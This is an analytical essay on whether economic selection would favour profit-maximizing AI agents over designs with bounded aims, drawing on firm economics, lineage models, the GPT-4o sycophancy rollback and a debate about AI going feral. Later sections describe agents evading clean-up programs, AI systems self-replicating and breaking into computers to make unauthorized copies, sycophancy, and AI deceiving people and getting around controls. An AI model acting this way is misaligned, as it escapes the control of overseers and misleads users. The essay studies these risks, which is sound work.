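Dosi and colleagues then tested how well productivity predicts a firm's sales growth. In the median industry, it explained between 14 and 19 percent of the variation, depending on the country. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity. Firms tended to grow in the same year they became more efficient, but firms that had been more efficient all along grew hardly any faster than their competitors. Productivity differed enough between firms for selection to have had an effect. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

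These results allow a rough comparison with the yearly advantages in the table. Growth rates of French firms within an industry had a standard deviation of about 20 percent. If a firm one standard deviation above average in productivity grew 10 percentage points a year faster than a firm one standard deviation below, productivity levels would explain about 6 percent of the variation in growth. Dosi and colleagues found that productivity levels explained close to none of it. The typical growth advantage of efficient French firms was therefore probably well below 0.1 a year. With an advantage of 0.02, efficient firms would take 460 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of the market.

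The obstacle seems to be turning profits into growth, a step that copying makes easier. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, an earlier study of French and Italian firms by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, found that more efficient firms earned persistently higher profits but didn't turn them into a larger share of the market. Neither efficiency nor profit had much to do with growth, and productivity explained only about 3 to 5 percent of the variation in growth rates.

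Selection among firms through growth is weak, and bankruptcy does not make up for it. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed newly founded American firms and found that the more productive ones were more likely to survive. Relative profitability had no significant effect on survival, and the two measures together explained only a modest part of the differences in survival between firms. Selection was stronger in services, in low-technology industries and in industries with many competitors. If AI agents follow the same pattern, a market with many small sellers of AI services would select among agent designs faster than one with a few large developers.

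A more recent study of Canadian tax records, *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025), found that firms with middling labour productivity increased their buildings and equipment fastest, while both the least and the most productive firms did so more slowly.

Part of the apparent weakness may come from how economists measure productivity. Most data record revenue per worker, not the quantity of goods each worker makes. If a bakery's workers each bake 10 percent more loaves than workers elsewhere, and it charges 10 percent less per loaf, its revenue per worker is slightly below average even though it is more efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from price in industries where they could observe prices and quantities. They found that efficient producers tend to charge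 less, and that earlier studies had therefore understated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a firm survive. Dosi and colleagues' measure is also based on revenue, so it may understate selection too.

On the other hand, Dosi and colleagues expect that other omitted factors exaggerated the link they found. Better materials, for instance, probably raise both a firm's productivity and its sales. It is hard to say which bias is larger, but selection among ordinary firms would have to be many times stronger than these estimates to match a yearly advantage of 1.

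### How slow selection can be in a model of AI lineages

Lo and Zhao give the clearest estimate for AI, using their model of lineages that divide their instances between helping people and only replicating. They prove that, over many training and deployment cycles, the logarithm of the ratio between two lineages' sizes changes by an average of s per cycle, as in the takeover formula. Luck adds fluctuations that grow with the square root of the number of cycles. If the favoured lineage starts at a fraction z of its rival's size, the expected time until it catches up is at least

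ln(1/z) / s

This is a minimum because shocks and calm periods change the ratio in jumps. The favoured lineage is therefore usually slightly ahead when it first catches up, and gaining that lead takes extra time.

In Lo and Zhao's example, where a shock hits in 5 percent of cycles, a lineage with half its instances helping grows about 0.017 per cycle faster than one whose instances all help. If the mixed lineage starts with one instance for every 99 of its rival's, it needs at least 275 cycles on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao assume a cycle lasts three months to a year, so this would take at least 69 to 275 years.

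Luck can hide such an advantage for a long time. In a normal cycle, the even mixture grows by about 5.6 percent relative to the lineage that always helps. In a shock, people restore only half of the mixture's instances, so its relative size halves. Over a hundred quarterly cycles, or 25 years, there is about a 13 percent chance of eight or more shocks, which would leave the mixture smaller relative to the other lineage than when it started.

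Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when people stop controlling which AIs replicate. They started with 101 equally large lineages, in which between 0 and 100 percent of instances help people. For 40 cycles, instances that replicated without helping people lost 30 percent of their successors, and people gave helpful instances extra resources. Lo and Zhao then removed the penalty and the reward and let selection continue in three versions of the model. The average share of instances that help people should eventually fall to 48, 20 or 38 percent, depending on the version.

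The share fell very slowly. Over the first 50 cycles without control, the average share was at least 87 percent in all three versions. The median time to come within five percentage points of the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, which is 150 to 550 years with quarterly cycles and 600 to 2,200 years with yearly cycles.

Selection is slow here because lineages close to the best mixture grow at nearly the same rate. In the simplest version of the model, where people judge perfectly and AIs cannot restore themselves, a lineage whose share of helping instances differs from the best share f\* by an amount d has a disadvantage of about

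p d² / (2(1 − p) f\*²)

per cycle, where p is the probability of a shock. Halving the distance from the best share therefore cuts the disadvantage to a quarter. With p = 0.05 and f\* = 0.5, a lineage that is five percentage points away loses only 0.00026 per cycle, so selection would need about 35,000 cycles to reduce it from 99 to 1 percent. For the same best share, rarer shocks slow selection roughly in proportion. The best share stays the same only if helping also costs less, so the lineages differ less in calm periods too.

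These numbers are a poor guide to how fast selection removes designs with large disadvantages. In the same example, the lineage that never helps disappears at the first shock, after 20 cycles on average. A maximizer that earns its owner several times what a bounded-aim design earns could take over within a few years, while one that earns slightly more might need centuries. The simulation is most informative about small differences, where it suggests that limits set while people controlled replication could last for human generations if only selection removed them.

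### Release cycles in 2025 and 2026

Developers now replace models at least as quickly as Lo and Zhao assume. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, GPT-5.1 on November 12 and GPT-5.2 on December 11, at intervals of 97 and 29 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, Opus 4.1 on August 5 and Opus 4.5 on November 24, at intervals of 75 and 111 days. Releases were still so close together in 2026 that Lo and Zhao used both Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 to prepare a single paper.

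Retirement takes longer and varies more. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 preview from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release. Old and new versions therefore often run side by side, which gives customers time to choose between them.

But three months is a short time for selection. If two designs start with equal shares and keep a constant advantage, their shares after one quarterly release cycle are:

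| Yearly growth advantage | Favoured design's share after three months |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 50.6% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 68% |

A design would need a yearly growth advantage of about 37 to go from a 1 percent share to 99 percent within three months, which means doubling relative to its rival about once a week. With ordinary differences in earnings, the developer replaces both designs long before selection makes either one dominant.

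Selection can continue across releases if a design's successor keeps the trait that gave the design its advantage. For example, a freight agent that searches without limit might win slightly more business in each version than rivals that limit their search, even though no version lasts long. Each new version would then start from the share of business the previous one had reached.

### A release is not quite a generation

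In biology, the individuals that reproduce most supply most of the next generation. An AI developer instead makes a successor, such as GPT-5.2 after GPT-5.1, by training or adjusting a model using research results, customer complaints and test scores, some of which come from products that failed. A release is therefore partly like a biological generation, because the successor usually keeps much of the earlier design, and partly a deliberate redesign.

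The transition between versions also doesn't work like selection. Suppose a developer moves its customers from an old version to a new one in 30 days, so that the new version's share rises from 1 to 99 percent. The takeover formula then gives a growth advantage of 112 a year, which no plausible difference in earnings produces. The share rose because the developer sent its customers' requests to another model, and it could have done so even if the new version earned less.

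Redesign can also be much faster than selection at finding good behaviour. In their companion paper, Lo and Zhao compare the two in a population facing a change in conditions. Before the change, a lineage grows fastest if 40 percent of its instances choose a certain action, and afterwards the best share is 60 percent. When the change happens, one instance in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best share, and the others keep the old one. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has recovered 99 percent of the growth it lost.

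Selection alone takes about 145 generations. The adapted lineage has a growth advantage of 0.081 and must expand from 0.01 percent to about 90 percent of the population, since the lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining error. According to the takeover formula, this expansion should take about 141 generations, which accounts for most of the total.

The time falls to 22 generations if the other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour each generation and passing on what it has learned. It falls to 6.2 generations if each generation also tries one variant that closes up to half of the gap before learning, and to 3.9 if each tries ten variants and keeps the best. If each generation is a quarterly release, selection alone takes 36 years, learning takes five and a half years, and learning with one variant takes about a year and a half.

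The learning rate and the size of the improvements are assumptions, so the exact ratios could differ for real developers. The order of the two effects is more informative, because learning, unlike selection, doesn't have to wait for a rare lineage to become common. When developers redesign a model at every release, redesign probably changes its behaviour much more than differences in growth between existing designs do. Dosi and colleagues found something similar among firms, where most productivity growth came from firms improving rather than from better firms displacing worse ones.

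The argument that selection favors maximizers depends partly on how developers decide what to redesign. If they mainly copy what earned money and drop what didn't, redesign changes agents in the same direction as selection, but faster. But developers also respond to regulators, to complaints and to their own views about what an agent should do. A bounded-aim design can spread for these reasons within one release cycle, even if it would have lost to a maximizer over many years of selection.

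### An environment that changes with every release

Each release also changes the conditions under which other designs compete. A freight agent, for example, might contact only ten carriers or every carrier in the country. If contacting the rest costs $50 in computing and saves $30 on the average shipment, the agent that stops at ten is better off by $20. If the price of AI of the same ability falls by two thirds within a year, contacting the rest costs about $17, and the agent that contacts every carrier is better off by about $13. If the carriers then start charging agents for quotes, and the extra quotes cost $20 per shipment, the total rises to about $37 and the agent that stops at ten is better off again, by about $7.

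A small advantage may never accumulate under such conditions. Suppose a design has an average advantage of 0.01 per quarterly release cycle, but each release randomly raises or lowers it by 0.10, so that each cycle is equally likely to bring an advantage of 0.11 or a disadvantage of 0.09. The design has a 40 percent chance of having lost ground after four years, and still about a 14 percent chance after 25 years. A design with a yearly advantage of 3 gains 0.75 per cycle, so changes of this size would never reverse its lead.

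Frequent change could still favour maximizers. An agent that weighs the cost of another quote against the likely saving would stop at ten carriers in the first year, continue past ten in the second and stop again once the carriers charged for quotes. A fixed limit of ten suits the first and third situations but loses money in the second. The maximizer therefore keeps an advantage even though the best amount of searching changes. A developer can reduce that advantage by revising the limit at each release, which may only require changing a number in the instructions. The maximizer also has to estimate costs and savings correctly, and its estimates can be out of date.

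Selection corrects small errors of this kind very slowly. Suppose, in Lo and Zhao's example, that developers test for the wrong target and train their agents so that 55 percent of instances choose the action, when the best share is 60 percent. A lineage with the best share has a growth advantage of about 0.005 per generation, so it needs about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population. With quarterly releases, that would take about 450 years, and the best share would have to stay at 60 percent throughout.

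## How copying can spread a design that a developer chose

Because agents can be copied exactly, a developer can run the design it prefers on every chip it controls, even if another design would earn more on the same chips. For example, it could choose a freight agent that stops after ten quotes over a higher-earning one without that limit. Exact copying might therefore protect designs from selection, because the developer decides how many instances to run, and what each instance earns affects that number only indirectly.

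### One decision changes every instance

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that changed how its chatbot ChatGPT behaved for all users. The chatbot became sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began reversing the update four days later.

The fault came from training, in which OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one new measure came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this measure and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

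Before launch, OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the standard test results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

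A design with a yearly growth advantage of 3 takes about three years to grow from 1 to 99 percent of instances. OpenAI's update spread that far in about a day, and removing it took about as long.

The withdrawal is good evidence that a developer can overrule what users reward, but weaker evidence that the developer gave anything up by doing so. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A chatbot that flatters people may get more thumbs-up ratings in a week but lose subscribers over a year. If so, the sycophantic version had lower fitness all along, and OpenAI only noticed this before the subscribers left.

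A single decision spreads a mistake just as fast. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and almost all of them got the same default personality. If thousands of companies had each chosen a chatbot independently, some would probably have kept the old one. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over bad behaviour even when user tests look good, which changes what it selects for.

### Paying for copies that earnings would not buy

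Outside money can also pay for more copies of a design that earns less than its rivals. Suppose the bounded design is the slower-growing of the two earlier freight agents, which each cost $4,800 a year to run. It earns a yearly surplus of $600 per instance, while the unlimited design earns $1,200. With full reinvestment, the bounded design therefore grows by 12.5 percent a year and the unlimited design by 25 percent.

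An investor who prefers the bounded agent could make one large payment. If its owner has 10,000 instances, $48 million buys another 10,000, and the unlimited design needs 6.6 years to catch up. But the payment doesn't change the growth rates. To keep the two designs level permanently, the investor has to add $600 per instance every year. Because the number of instances grows, the annual cost rises from $6 million in the first year to $45 million in the tenth, and totals about $200 million over the decade.

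The investor could reasonably do this if it expects a law against unlimited agents, or thinks the bounded agent will earn more once customers trust it.

A company that owns its chips still makes $600 a year on each instance if it runs only the bounded agent. It gives up another $600 that it could have earned, but that cost is less visible than a loss and gives the company no reason to close.

None of this favours bounded designs in particular, since investors could just as well fund a maximizer that loses money today if they expect it to dominate the market later.

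### A limit that spreads with a new ability

When a useful mutation spreads through a population, nearby genes on the same chromosome spread with it, even if they are slightly harmful. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A limit on an AI agent's aims could spread the same way if it arrives with a large improvement in ability.

Suppose a new release multiplies a design's growth factor by 1.5, and its bounded aims cost it 5 percent of that growth. An older rival has a growth factor of 1.0. The new design's factor is

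1.5 × 0.95 = 1.425

so it wins easily. Starting with 10 percent of instances, it reaches 90 percent in about 12 release cycles, although its limit slows it down in every one of them. The limit could cost as much as a third of the design's growth before the older rival kept up.

Then the rival gets the same ability without the limit. Its growth factor is now 1.5, and the bounded design loses 5 percent relative to it in every cycle. To fall from 90 to 10 percent of instances, the ratio between the two designs has to shrink by a factor of 81, which takes

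ln(81) / −ln(0.95) ≈ 86 cycles

or more than 21 years with quarterly releases. The decline is so much slower than the rise because the ability is worth far more than the limit costs. Each cycle in which only the bounded design has the ability makes up for almost seven cycles in which both have it. If the two designs start with equal shares, the lead has the following effect:

| Cycles before the rival catches up | Bounded design's share by then | Further cycles until it is back at 50% |
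| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% | 7 |
| 4 | 80% | 28 |
| 8 | 94% | 55 |

A developer that produces an improvement of this size every seven cycles, and keeps it to itself for one cycle, could hold its share indefinitely with the limit in place. But if the limit instead cuts the design's growth factor by 30 percent, the bounded design still beats the older rival at first, with a growth factor of 1.05. Once the rival catches up, the bounded design's share falls from 90 to 10 percent in about 12 cycles, or three years.

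The figures are invented, and they assume that the ability and the limit stay together. Neighbouring genes separate only when chromosomes exchange pieces, which may take many generations, but a limit written as one line of instructions can be lost as soon as someone deletes that line. A limit that comes from training is harder to remove, so it should spread further with the ability.

### Giving up some hacking skill

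Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, deliberately removed some hacking ability from a model it was otherwise improving. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

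The rest of the model got better. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model has the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, for which Moonshot used much more computing power across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* lists coding, 3D modelling and financial research among the improvements. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, a month after the weights came out, the model led all open-weight models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

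The numbers resemble those in the hitchhiking example. The cut lowered the model's score by about a tenth, but the model still scored more than twice as high as the one it replaced. Someone choosing an open-weight model in December got the reduced hacking skill along with the best general performance available.

However, Moonshot limited a capability rather than an aim. A model may pursue its goals as hard as it can, or stop as soon as it has done what its owner asked, however much it knows about hacking. The cut may also have lost Moonshot little business, since most customers who want help with code or financial research do not need an agent that can break into computers. By contrast, a limit on how long a freight agent searches affects the work that its customers pay for. The index also measures performance, so ranking first on it does not show how many instances people run.

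Moonshot also has less control over the design than OpenAI had over GPT-4o. OpenAI could withdraw its update because ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI manages. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot make them go back to an earlier version or stop them from training the missing skill back in.

### Stored weights and error correction

A developer who wants to keep a design unchanged can store it more safely than any organism stores its genes. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Their argument relies partly on digital error correction, which computers already use.

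A simple way to protect a file from errors is to keep three copies in different places and compare them regularly. Wherever one copy differs from the other two, the computer restores the value that the two share. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping between monthly checks. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 16 trillion bits, so a single copy would pick up about 16 errors a month. With three copies, an error survives only if the same bit flips in two of them in the same month. If the copies fail independently, that happens somewhere in the file about once in 1.7 billion years.

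An agent that learns on the job can still change by adding to its notes and acting on them. Its owner can undo this by deleting the notes and restarting from the stored design. Finnveden and colleagues also point out that an institution could keep its original AIs and consult them whenever it was unsure what its goals required. When the original is stored, a limit on the agent's behavior can last just as long whether or not it brings in business.

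Error correction protects only a file, though, and developers replace their models every few months. They can copy a line of instructions unchanged from one model to the next, but the new model may interpret it differently. They have to instill a trained tendency again in each successor, and they can't check that they succeeded by comparing bits.

A design can also stay unchanged and still become rare. Finnveden and colleagues reach their very long time spans by assuming an institution able to defend itself against every outside threat. A freight company without that power could use perfect backups to preserve its agent's limit for a century and still lose all its customers.

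### The comparison with domestication

If people decide which designs get copied, AI development may resemble dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this comparison in *The Selfish Machine* to answer Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection will favour selfish AIs.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. But these are minimum conditions, which very different processes meet. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore places cases of selection on several scales, with clear Darwinian cases at one end and marginal ones at the other. In a clear case, individuals vary widely, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes in a trait usually cause small changes in success, and success depends on what an individual is like rather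 than on accident.

Marginal cases lack some of these features. Empires expand at each other's expense, for example, but they have no distinct offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves and spread at different rates, but they do not mutate.

AI agents also differ somewhat from the clear cases. Their designers supply most of the variation, and a successor may differ greatly from its predecessor. Developers also borrow freely from one another, so a design may inherit features from many others besides its direct ancestor. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection, which works best when lines of descent stay separate. Borrowing also weakens hitchhiking, because a rival can copy a new ability without the limit that came with it.

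Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet breeders have made most of them gentle, because people usually kill a dog that attacks them or at least keep it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which also cover breeding, but then predicts the selfishness that comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners.

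Under one definition, an animal is domesticated while people control its reproduction and feral once it escapes that control. House cats are a doubtful case because most of them choose their own mates. By this standard AI systems are still domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual view that domestic species are those under human control, and say that such species arose from a wider range of relationships. The argument about AI requires only that people decide which designs to copy, whether or not that counts as domestication.

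Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The same reservation applies to maximizers, perhaps more strongly. Hardly anyone wants a dog that bites its owner, but greyhound breeders wanted speed and kept selecting for more of it. Similarly, a manufacturer that wants the lowest possible freight bill may well choose an agent that never stops looking for savings. The comparison with domestication therefore gives us reason to expect bounded aims only if buyers or developers want them.

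### What buyers and regulators reward

Breeders of AI also compete with one another, and a breeder whose agents earn too little may have to give up its principles. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete hard for passengers, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe under strict regulation.

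In a shorter version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry extends this to rival governments, which may want powerful weapons but have no use for an AI that turns on its makers.

These examples work because the people who choose or regulate the technology also suffer when it fails, as airline passengers do in a crash. But when a freight agent breaks a rule to get a lower price, the harm may fall on a carrier or a competitor while the manufacturer that chose the agent saves money. Competition would protect a limit on such behaviour only if courts, regulators or customers made breaking the rule cost the manufacturer money. Boudry and Friederich similarly say that their own examples depend on consumer preferences, safety rules and liability laws.

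They also name two ways AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. A reactor can fail in a fairly small number of known ways, while a general AI system has too many uses for anyone to list all the ways it might cause harm. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand the inside of a large model. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when a new variety of potato turned out to be poisonous.

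### When breeding could give way to uncontrolled evolution

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, accept the distinction but doubt that people will stay in control. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. A sealed ecosystem already exists in the computer simulation Tierra, where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and where parasites that nobody designed have evolved.

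Müller and colleagues think that AI differs from farm animals in the traits people select for. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which also makes the systems better at deceiving people and getting around controls.

The researchers also warn that imperfect control selects for agents that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running without permission, and a clean-up program deletes 99.9 percent of those it can detect. If 100 of the million carry a change that hides them from the program, all 100 survive, along with about 1,000 of the others. The hidden type has gone from 0.01 percent of the copies to 9 percent in one round. If the survivors multiply at the same rate and the program runs again, the hidden type makes up 99 percent. This requires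 variation among the copies, since exact copies would all be equally easy to find. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the researchers' conclusion that human control over the reproduction of AI has to be centralized and complete.

Boudry replied in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, an essay in Quillette, and a very similar essay on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argued that greater intelligence does not make an AI want to escape. His example was chess programs, which now play far better than any person but are no harder to control than they used to be. The example is less reassuring for agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while a freight agent may send messages, spend money and run software on the kind of computer that stores the agent's own files.

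The two sides also disagree about open weights. Müller and colleagues argue that when anyone can copy and change a model, many people with different purposes shape what spreads, so the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry points out that thousands of separate breeders produced the old varieties of crops and dogs, and that their differing tastes led to different breeds instead of a single aggressive one. His reply is good where users want different things, but weaker if most want an agent that earns as much as possible, because independent breeders with the same goal will tend to choose similar designs.

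How close AI development is to moving beyond breeding, in which developers choose which agents reproduce, depends partly on how one classifies current research. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry answers that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce successors. Both descriptions are accurate, but only Boudry's concerns who controls reproduction today.

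In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can fail even while people remain in charge, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures. If a design fails disastrously in one task in a million, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A million copies of that design, each doing one task a day, would produce about one disaster a day.

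In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agreed that this carries some risk, but noted that breeders have nearly always judged animals by what they could see. He also argued that language models have no interests of their own, so they don't deceive anyone for their own benefit. Even if he is right, a developer can misjudge a design without being deceived. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o although nobody had tried to hide it. This case supports what Müller and colleagues said about how breeders can go wrong. It also supports what Boudry said about how breeders respond, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and removed it.

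Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. They say that evolution did not produce these abilities, but that the abilities could allow the change from breeding to an ecosystem. An escaped agent running on other people's machines would not pay for its chips, so it would avoid the cost that holds back a freight agent that searches all night. It would also have no owner who could decide to switch it off.

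Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Regulators would still need to know when a system is so close to evolving on its own that it needs such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that this requires measurable thresholds, and that an assessment should cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities.

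### How long a choice can hold

As long as people control copying, they can keep a less fit design common, but only while someone subsidizes it or rivals lack the unbounded version.

A company can pay the difference for a long time and still lose its design's dominance. Suppose it starts with 70 percent of all freight agents, runs only the bounded kind and spends its whole surplus on more instances. It makes a profit every year, but the number of its instances grows by 12.5 percent a year while the number of its rivals' unlimited ones grows by 25 percent. Its share therefore falls to 50 percent after eight years and to 10 percent after 29. To prevent this, the company has to find another $600 per instance every year from investors or from its other businesses. If a new chief executive or a worried lender ends those payments, the company's share starts to fall from its level at that time.

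Rivals may lack the unbounded version because they do not know how to build it or because the law forbids it. A law that binds every seller removes the difference in growth, but if the law covers only one country, companies that can serve the same customers from elsewhere can still grow faster by selling the unbounded version. With open weights, rivals may have that version almost at once, because anyone who downloads the model can write instructions without the limit or try to remove it with further training.

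## When rivals copy the winning design instead of failing

A company whose agent loses business can switch to the winner's design, or something close to it, instead of closing. Suppose ten freight companies each run an agent of their own design. One design earns more than the rest, and within a year the other nine companies adopt it. All ten companies are still in business, but nine of the ten designs have disappeared.

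The claim about AI agents concerns designs, so it could come true even in an industry where no company ever goes bankrupt. A design's fitness rises when rivals adopt it, just as it does when its first owner grows, because both add instances of the design. The most profitable company can therefore stay small while its competitors spread its design, whereas selection among firms requires profitable firms to expand.

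Dosi and colleagues found weak selection among manufacturers, but some of the firms that became more productive may have done so by copying a competitor. If so, selection was stronger among methods than among firms, though the data don't separate imitation from invention.

Imitation can be much faster than growth. By reinvestment alone, a freight agent that earns $480 a year more than its rival needs 92 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of instances. Now suppose there are many companies of equal size. Every quarter, each compares its earnings with those of one randomly chosen competitor, and half of those that see a better result switch to the competitor's design. If x is the share of companies with the better design, it rises each quarter by

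½ x(1 − x)

and goes from 1 to 99 percent in about four and a half years. The size of the earnings gap does not appear in the formula, because imitators only need to see that there is one.

Companies may find it hard to tell which design is better. If luck puts the worse design ahead in 45 of every 100 comparisons, companies switch to it almost as often as they switch to the better one. The better design then spreads a tenth as fast as it would if every comparison were right, and takes about 46 years to spread.

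### Copying whoever earned most

Firms that copy the most successful competitor don't necessarily end up maximizing profit. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim can fail when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's decisions affect the price its competitors get. Such a firm can give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more. This lowers its own chance of survival but leaves it more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful, though the firm need not intend any harm.

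Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. One firm nevertheless raises its output to 5, which costs it 1 and costs its rival 4. If the rival copies whoever earned more, it moves to 5 as well, and the same thing can happen again:

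| Outputs | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two firms are now stuck. If one goes back to producing 5, the price rises to 1 and that firm earns 5 instead of nothing. But its rival still produces 6 and earns 6, so the rival has no reason to copy it. Both firms sell at the same price, so the one that sells more always earns more as long as the price is above cost.

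*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved a general version for any number of identical firms. Each firm copies the output of whoever earned most in the last period, and very occasionally picks an output at random. In the long run, the firms spend almost all their time at the output where the price just covers the cost of one more unit. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended the result to other kinds of competition, including contests for a prize and the use of a shared resource. Freight agents that all send requests to the same carriers share such a resource, because the carriers have limited time to answer.

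Imitation makes the firms in this example compete more aggressively than maximizing profit would. If each firm had maximized its profit given the other's output, both would have stayed at 4. Imitation has this effect because the firms share a market. If they sold in separate towns, where the price was 12 minus the firm's own output, a firm would earn 36 by producing 6 and 35 by producing 7. Copying the higher earner would then lead both firms to the most profitable output.

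The effect of imitation also depends on the number of firms. With two firms, output is 50 percent higher when they imitate than when each maximizes its own profit, but with a hundred firms it is only 1 percent higher. The effect could therefore be large among the few developers that sell the strongest AI models, and negligible among thousands of small companies that use them.

A satisficer can interrupt the process. When the first firm produces 5 and the second produces 4, the second earns 12. If it counts 11 as good enough, it doesn't copy. The first firm has then lost 1 in profit by raising its output from 4 to 5, and may go back to 4. But if the first firm stays at 5 and both firms reinvest their profits, it grows faster than the satisficer even without imitation, which is Schaffer's point.

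### When the leader was just lucky in its costs

An imitator sees that a competitor earned more but may not know why. Suppose the first firm in the example receives a subsidy of 2 whatever it produces. Both firms start with an output of 6. The first firm cuts its output to 5 and earns 5 plus the subsidy, or 7, while its rival earns 6. The rival copies the cut, although the first firm earned more only because of the subsidy.

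Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007) proved in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* that even a tiny fixed advantage can undo Vega-Redondo's result. If firms can adjust output in small enough steps, they will spend some time at every possible common output, from very low to very high.

They then tested this on 45 students, who played in groups of three for 60 rounds. The price was 120 minus total output, and production was free. The students didn't know the price rule or that production was free, but after each round they saw what the others had chosen and earned. An output of 20 each would have maximized the group's earnings. At 30 each, no student could have earned more by changing only their own output, and at 40 each they would have earned nothing.

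The average choice was 34.1 when all three students had the same costs and 34.7 when one received a bonus in every round. In both cases, the most common choice was 40, and earnings were about 40 percent lower than they would have been at 30. So aggressive competition continued despite a cost difference that in theory should have disrupted it. It may not last in longer contests, since Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that their subjects were drawn to imitation only at first.

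Companies that copy AI designs can make the same mistake. A company may be the most profitable freight business in the country only because it has cheap chips. Competitors that copy its agent also copy whatever limits the agent has, or its lack of limits. The trait spreads much as a hitchhiking gene does, except that the competitors don't get the cheap chips that gave the first company its advantage.

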